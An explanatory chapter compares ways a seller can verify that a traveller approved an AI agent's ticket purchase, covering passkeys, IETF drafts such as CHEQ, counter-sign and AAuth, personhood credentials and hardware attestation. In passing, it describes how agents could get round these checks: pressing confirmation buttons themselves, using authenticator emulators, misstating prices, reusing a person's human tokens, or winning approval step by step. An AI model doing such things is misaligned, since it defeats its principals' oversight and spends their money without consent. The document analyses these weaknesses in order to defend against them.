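Proof that a traveller approved a booking has to depend on something the agent can't do alone, such as pressing the traveller's finger to a sensor. Most phones and laptops can already record that kind of action. Engineers have also drafted protocols for sending an approval to the seller, letting the seller require one, or proving that an agent is acting for a person.

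### A fingerprint on the traveller's phone

A passkey is a key pair that replaces a password. The traveller's device holds the private key and the website holds the public one. The part of the device that uses the private key is called the authenticator. W3C's *Web Authentication*, the standard behind passkeys, describes how a site and an authenticator communicate. If an airline used a passkey to confirm the $240 ticket, the exchange would go as follows:

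1. The airline's server sends a challenge, which is a string it has never used before.
2. The browser passes the challenge to the authenticator and adds the address of the site that is asking.
3. The authenticator asks the traveller for a touch, a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN.
4. It signs the challenge together with a short record. One bit of the record means that a user was present, and another means that the device verified who the user was.
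5. The airline checks the signature with the public key it stored when the traveller registered, then reads the two bits.

Presence is much weaker evidence than verification. Corbado's *User Presence*, a glossary entry from a company that sells passkey software, explains that a touch is enough for presence but doesn't establish who the user is. Verification needs a biometric or a PIN. Signing in with a passkey always includes the presence test, as Waite (2024) pointed out to the standard's working group, but the site has to ask for verification. An airline that wants approval from the cardholder, rather than from a child holding the phone, should require verification and check the bit that records it.

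According to W3C (2025), the response proves the "presence and consent" of the user who registered. The challenge determines what the user consented to. If it is only a random string, the traveller has agreed only to sign in, and an agent could then book anything during that session. The airline could instead calculate the challenge from the flight, the price, the refund terms and a random string, so that the signature is valid only for that booking.

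The traveller also has to see what they are signing. A passkey prompt normally shows the website but not the fare, so an agent that controls the browser could misstate the price. AP2's trusted surface is meant to solve this problem. The airline could send the details to the traveller's phone, which the agent doesn't control. Secure Payment Confirmation, another W3C design, makes the browser display the payee and the amount and includes both in the data the passkey signs.

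All this assumes that the authenticator is genuine. Developers test websites with software that imitates an authenticator and sets both bits even when nobody is present. A traveller tired of prompts could register this software and let the agent approve its own purchases. At registration, a site can ask for the manufacturer's proof of the authenticator's model, but many passkeys that sync between devices don't supply it.

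Even a genuine response proves only that somebody made a gesture the device accepted. A traveller who reads every term leaves the same record as one who approves without reading because of approval fatigue. The airline could also record how long the details were on the screen. Approving two pages of terms in two seconds would suggest that the traveller didn't read them, but a minute could mean that the traveller read carefully or left the phone on a table.

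The FIDO Alliance says passkeys are available on virtually every modern computing device. According to its website, W3C made the third version of the passkey standard a formal Recommendation on 25 August 2026. Websites mostly use passkeys for signing in, not for approving what an agent does.

The working group on agents that the FIDO Alliance announced in April may change that. The alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* lists phishing-resistant ways for users to authorise agents, and ways for agents to sign in for users without holding their passwords or keys. If agents can sign in by themselves, a successful sign-in will be weaker evidence that a person is there, and sellers will need a fresh gesture from the user for each purchase that matters.

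### Confirmation outside the agent's control

*CHEQ*, an IETF draft (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025), gives the example of a traveller who discusses business class and coach with an agent at length, then says "go ahead and book it". The agent misunderstands and books business class. Having the agent ask "are you sure?" might not help, because the model that misunderstood the traveller would also write the question.

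CHEQ therefore adds a confirmation server that no language model controls. The airline can run this server itself or rely on a third party that the traveller trusts. For the $240 ticket, the steps would be:

1. The agent asks the airline to book. The airline recognises that an agent is asking and finds a rule that requires confirmation, for example for flights over $100.
2. The airline holds the request and replies with three web addresses: one for the confirmation server, one for the details of the booking and one for the result.
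3. The agent passes the addresses to the traveller's browser, which opens the confirmation server. The traveller logs in.
4. The confirmation server fetches the details, including the flight, date and price, which the airline has signed.
5. The traveller accepts or refuses. If the traveller accepts, the confirmation server adds its own signature and sends the record to the airline.
6. The agent checks the third address until it learns whether it has a ticket.

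A confirmation page gives the airline evidence that a particular account accepted a particular flight at a particular price, and the agent has no chance to reword the details. A bank could also use such a page to collect account numbers without revealing them to the agent, which would learn only that the transfer went through.

CHEQ doesn't try to verify that the user is human. Rosenberg and colleagues assume that the login is enough, which is doubtful for an agent like Comet that works inside the user's browser. Such an agent might find the user already logged in and press the confirmation button itself. The confirmation server could prevent most of this by requiring a passkey with user verification at step 5. An undeclared agent could avoid the procedure, because the airline asks for confirmation only if it recognises an agent at step 1.

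The draft by Rosenberg and colleagues expired in April 2026 with its detailed specification still blank. Newer drafts use the same idea, and in some of them the signature comes from the approver instead of a server.

*counter-sign* (Kumaresan, 2026) separates proposing an action from authorising it. The agent signs a proposal that names the action, the people who may approve it and a deadline. Each approver then signs a yes or a no with their own key, which can be a passkey. If an action needs two approvers, the service that carries the messages can't forge their approvals, because it doesn't hold their keys. But with a single approver, the draft also lets the service vouch for the decision. A traveller buying a ticket is a single approver, so the airline should insist on the traveller's own signature.

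Kumaresan also covers requests that nobody answers. In one example, an agent asks to release a payment to a supplier and gets no response within 600 seconds. The request fails, and the service signs a record that it timed out, so nobody can later claim that the finance controller tacitly agreed.

The weak point is the register that connects keys to approvers. The organisation vouches for each entry, so it could enrol a script's key under its controller's name, and the script's signatures would all pass the checks. The draft does not cover a thief using an approver's device.

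*EP Authorization Receipts* (IETF, 2026), another individual draft, proposes receipts that anyone can check offline to confirm that an authorised human approved a specific action exactly once. Whoever starts an action is not allowed to approve it. *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (Dalugoda, 2026) has weaker requirements. An issuer signs a record on the person's behalf, and the record describes the task in free text, so an airline would have to take the issuer's word that a traveller wanted "a ticket for Friday". Dalugoda intends the record as evidence for later and leaves enforcement to the application. Both Kumaresan and Dalugoda refer to published code, but a seller can't use either scheme until agents and approvers adopt it too.

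### Sellers that ask for a person

A seller doesn't have to wait for an agent to declare its supervision. Under Hardt (2026), in *AAuth Protocol*, an individual IETF draft last updated on 25 September 2026, the airline can refuse to go on until someone has acted. When the agent asks to book the ticket, the airline can answer with a requirement. Two of the possible requirements can bring in a person:

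- With "interaction", the airline sends the address of a web page and a short code. The agent gets the traveller to that page, then checks back until the traveller has finished there.
- With "approval", the airline seeks approval by another route, such as a phone notification, an email or an administrator's review, while the agent waits.

The airline can set different requirements for different parts of its site. It might let any agent look at fares but require the traveller for a non-refundable booking. It wouldn't need to know the agent's autonomy level or trust its claims about supervision.

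The code in the first method has at least eight characters and connects the traveller's browser to the waiting request. The agent sees the code too, so Hardt forbids servers to treat it as permission. An attacker could send the traveller a link containing the attacker's own code, hoping that the traveller will approve the attacker's booking. Showing the traveller the full request makes this attack easier to spot. Sending a notification through the traveller's existing account avoids the attack, because the traveller doesn't follow a link.

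How much the airline learns depends on who runs the page. If the airline shows the booking on its own page and requires a passkey with verification, it gets direct evidence of the traveller's gesture. It can also rely on the traveller's "person server", a service that the traveller chooses to manage consent and identity. The service then sends the airline a signed token as confirmation that the traveller has consented, and the airline has to trust the service.

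The person server may have approved a request without asking a person. Hardt calls whoever evaluates an agent's request the "supervisor", which is the person by default. But the person server can give the job to another server, and the airline can't tell the difference. Hardt's July version explicitly described the decision-maker as "human or AI". The "person" for whom an agent acts can also be an organisation. An airline that wants a human's approval should therefore get it through its own page, or find out how the person server makes decisions.

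A person server that other computers can reach must authenticate whoever approves a request. One that runs only on the traveller's own computer is exempt if the operating system restricts access to it. This exemption is convenient for people who run their own agents, but an agent with full control of the computer might be able to approve its own requests.

Hardt also considers how an agent could influence the person's decision. The agent may give a reason for its request, such as "this is the cheapest flight that suits you", which the traveller reads on the consent screen. The person server must visibly separate the agent's text from the airline's description. If the airline has described the same action, the server also must not base a decision on the agent's text alone.

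An agent could still win approval in small steps. The traveller might let it compare fares, then hold a seat, then pay for a ticket they would have refused to buy at the start. Hardt recommends that the person server show everything the traveller has already accepted whenever the agent asks to widen its task. This makes the whole purchase easier to judge but gives the traveller more to read each time.

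AAuth also lets an agent signal that a person can be reached. The agent lists "interaction" among its capabilities, which means that it can get a user to a web page. This is only a claim, but the airline can test it by asking for the user. If the traveller is asleep, the request eventually times out. While waiting, the airline may hold the last seat for an hour and lose another customer.

A guesthouse owner could get similar confirmation without software by asking the traveller to call, although a convincing voice may also be an AI. Few sellers are likely to be using AAuth yet. Hardt lists four implementations and describes all of them as exploratory.

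### One credential per person

A seller sometimes cares less about whether the buyer approved a purchase than about whether 500 buyers are really 500 people. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking this with a credential that lets people prove online that they are real without revealing who they are. An issuer gives each person at most one, and neither the issuer nor the websites can use it to track the person across sites.

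In outline, a credential could work like this:

1. The issuer checks that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials, for example by examining an identity document or scanning an iris.
2. The applicant's device creates a secret number, and the issuer signs it in a disguised form, without seeing it.
3. When the person visits an airline's site, the device combines the secret with the site's name to calculate a pseudonym. The person always gets the same pseudonym at that airline and a different one everywhere else.
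4. The device sends the pseudonym with a zero-knowledge proof, which is a calculation that convinces the airline that the pseudonym comes from a validly signed secret without revealing the secret.

The airline could then limit each person to two tickets in a sale without learning anyone's name. If the airline accepted credentials from several issuers, one person could get a credential from each and buy more than two tickets.

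*HTTP Agent Profile (HAP)* (Dhir, 2025) uses simpler anonymous tokens to separate people's web traffic from agents'. A person's browser presents a "human token", and the site treats the visitor like any other customer. An agent signs its requests, and the site may limit or charge it. If a visit has neither a token nor a signature, the site applies its existing checks. The company that issues human tokens can't link a token it issued to the one a site receives, so it can't use them to track people's browsing.

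A user's agent may present both a human token and its own signature to show that it is working within a particular person's browsing session. The site could let such an agent read pages free at a human pace and charge it for bulk access. Together, the two signals come close to showing that a person is present, but the device may have obtained the token earlier. Dhir's lanes also give agents a reason to cheat, because if only agents pay, an agent inside someone's browser can save money by presenting that person's human tokens without its own signature.

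A person can also deliberately lend a personhood credential to an agent. World, a company co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, issues a World ID to people whose irises it has scanned with a device called the Orb. They can use World's AgentKit software to delegate that ID to an agent, which can then prove that it acts for a unique real person without revealing who, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. AgentKit works with x402, a protocol for payments by agents that Coinbase and Cloudflare developed. PYMNTS's *World and Coinbase Turn AI Agents Into Trusted Shoppers* describes AgentKit as a limited beta for developers who are building agents and have a verified World ID.

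World calls such an agent "human-backed", a term that could easily mislead a seller. The proof shows that a verified person delegated an ID to the agent, but not that this person approved the $240 ticket, is watching the agent or remembers setting it up. The airline also can't bill the person, because it doesn't know who they are.

AgentKit is more useful for limiting what one person can do with many agents. Owners on Moltbook controlled an average of 88 agents each, and a site that counted people instead of accounts could have given each owner one vote. A ticket seller could likewise stop someone from sending 1,000 agents to the same sale.

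People can get around the limit by renting other people's credentials, but they have to pay to do it. Suppose a ticket tout pays 500 people $5 each for the use of their credentials, buys two tickets with each and makes $40 on every ticket. After subtracting $2,500 for the credentials from the $40,000 made on tickets, the tout keeps $37,500. If the tout made only $2 on each ticket, renting would lose $500. Issuers could make lending harder by requiring a fresh face scan for every use, but the owner would then have to be present each time, which would make delegating to an agent much less convenient.

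Sellers should also check what kind of proof they are getting. Dalugoda's HDP record has an optional field for evidence that the principal is human. The field can hold a World ID proof, a biometric reference or a token from a solved CAPTCHA, and the application decides what the contents mean. A seller that checked only whether the field was filled would treat a solved CAPTCHA the same as a biometric reference.

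### Hardware that vouches for the agent's software

Instead of collecting evidence from the traveller, the airline could collect it from the computer that runs the agent. Some processors have a protected area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to alter. They can prove to an outsider which program is running there, a process called remote attestation:

1. The processor loads the agent's control program into the protected area and calculates a hash of it.
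2. The airline sends a random string. The processor signs the string and the hash with a key that the chip's maker has certified.
3. The airline checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a version that auditors have examined.

If the hashes match, the airline knows that the agent's control program is the one the auditors read. The auditors may have confirmed that this program never sends a payment before it receives an approval. The language model doesn't have to run in the protected area, because ordinary code around it can block the payment. A deployer couldn't secretly substitute a program that records an approval whenever a timer runs out, because that program would have a different hash.

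The airline has to trust the auditors and the chip's maker, and researchers have broken the protections of several such chips. The hash also has to cover the program's settings. Otherwise, the user could switch to a mode that doesn't ask for approval without changing the hash. Every update changes the hash, so auditors would have to check each new version, as certifiers would with autonomy certificates.

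Even a perfect attestation shows only that the program waits for an approval. That approval might come from a traveller who has read the terms, one who taps without looking, or a script that presses the button. The program could require a passkey response with user verification before every payment, which would rule out simple scripts. But the processor can measure only the program, so it cannot show that the person thought about the purchase.

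Cloud companies already rent out computers that support remote attestation, but using it to verify an agent's approval step is still mostly a proposal. Hardt allows the tokens that identify agents to carry claims about attested software and protected hardware, but leaves the details to other specifications. A draft submitted to the IETF in February 2026 would use remote attestation as evidence of how a system recorded an agent's conversations. That could help an auditor who suspects that a deployer wrote its approval records after a complaint.

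### The six methods and the $240 ticket

The table shows what the airline could check if the traveller's agent used each method.

| Method | What the airline could verify | What it would have to assume | Current use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey with verification, signing the booking's details | The traveller's registered device accepted a fingerprint, face or PIN for this ticket | The authenticator is genuine and the traveller saw the real details | Common for signing in, not for approving agents' purchases |
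| CHEQ | The confirmation server recorded that the traveller's account accepted this ticket | The server is honest and the agent didn't use the traveller's login | Expired draft |
| counter-sign | A key enrolled in the traveller's name approved this ticket | Whoever enrolled the key gave it to the traveller | Draft with published code |
| AAuth, on the airline's own page | Somebody completed the page before the booking went through | The page's login keeps agents out | Draft with exploratory software |
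| Personhood credential | A real person obtained the credential, and perhaps delegated it to this agent | The issuer checks people properly | Limited beta, for AgentKit |
| Hardware attestation | The agent's program waits for an approval before it pays | The chip is secure and the auditors read the code correctly | Available in the cloud, proposed for agents |

The airline would do best to combine AAuth's requirement with a passkey. The airline would hold the seat, show the flight, price and refund terms on its own page, and ask for a verified response that covers those details. It would then not have to rely on a promise from the agent or its deployer, and the traveller could approve the purchase in a few seconds. If the traveller wants the agent to buy a ticket overnight, limits signed in advance would work better, because the traveller would not have to be awake to approve the purchase.

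### Supervision that leaves nothing to check

All these methods work best when a person approves one action at a particular moment. They can also record approval of a plan, such as one for a trip, but the signature won't show whether the final booking is what the traveller had in mind.

Live monitoring is much harder to prove than approval, because watching without stepping in produces no action for a device to sign. A deployer could ask for a fingerprint every ten minutes, but a six-hour search for fares would then require 36, and each would show only that the traveller was there at that moment. The traveller could ignore the agent between prompts, and would probably soon respond to them by reflex.

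An airline can't check a record of a review before a sale if the review happens afterward. A deployer can sign a promise to read 5% of its agents' conversations next week, but only a later audit can show whether it kept the promise.

It is even harder to prove that a person understood what they approved. The airline's page could ask the traveller which day the flight leaves before accepting a fingerprint. A wrong answer would be a useful warning, but a correct one would prove little if an agent read the page and supplied it.

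An approver may also understand the action but have no real power to refuse it. If a travel company tells its reviewer to approve every booking or lose the job, the reviewer's passkey will still produce a valid signature with both bits set.
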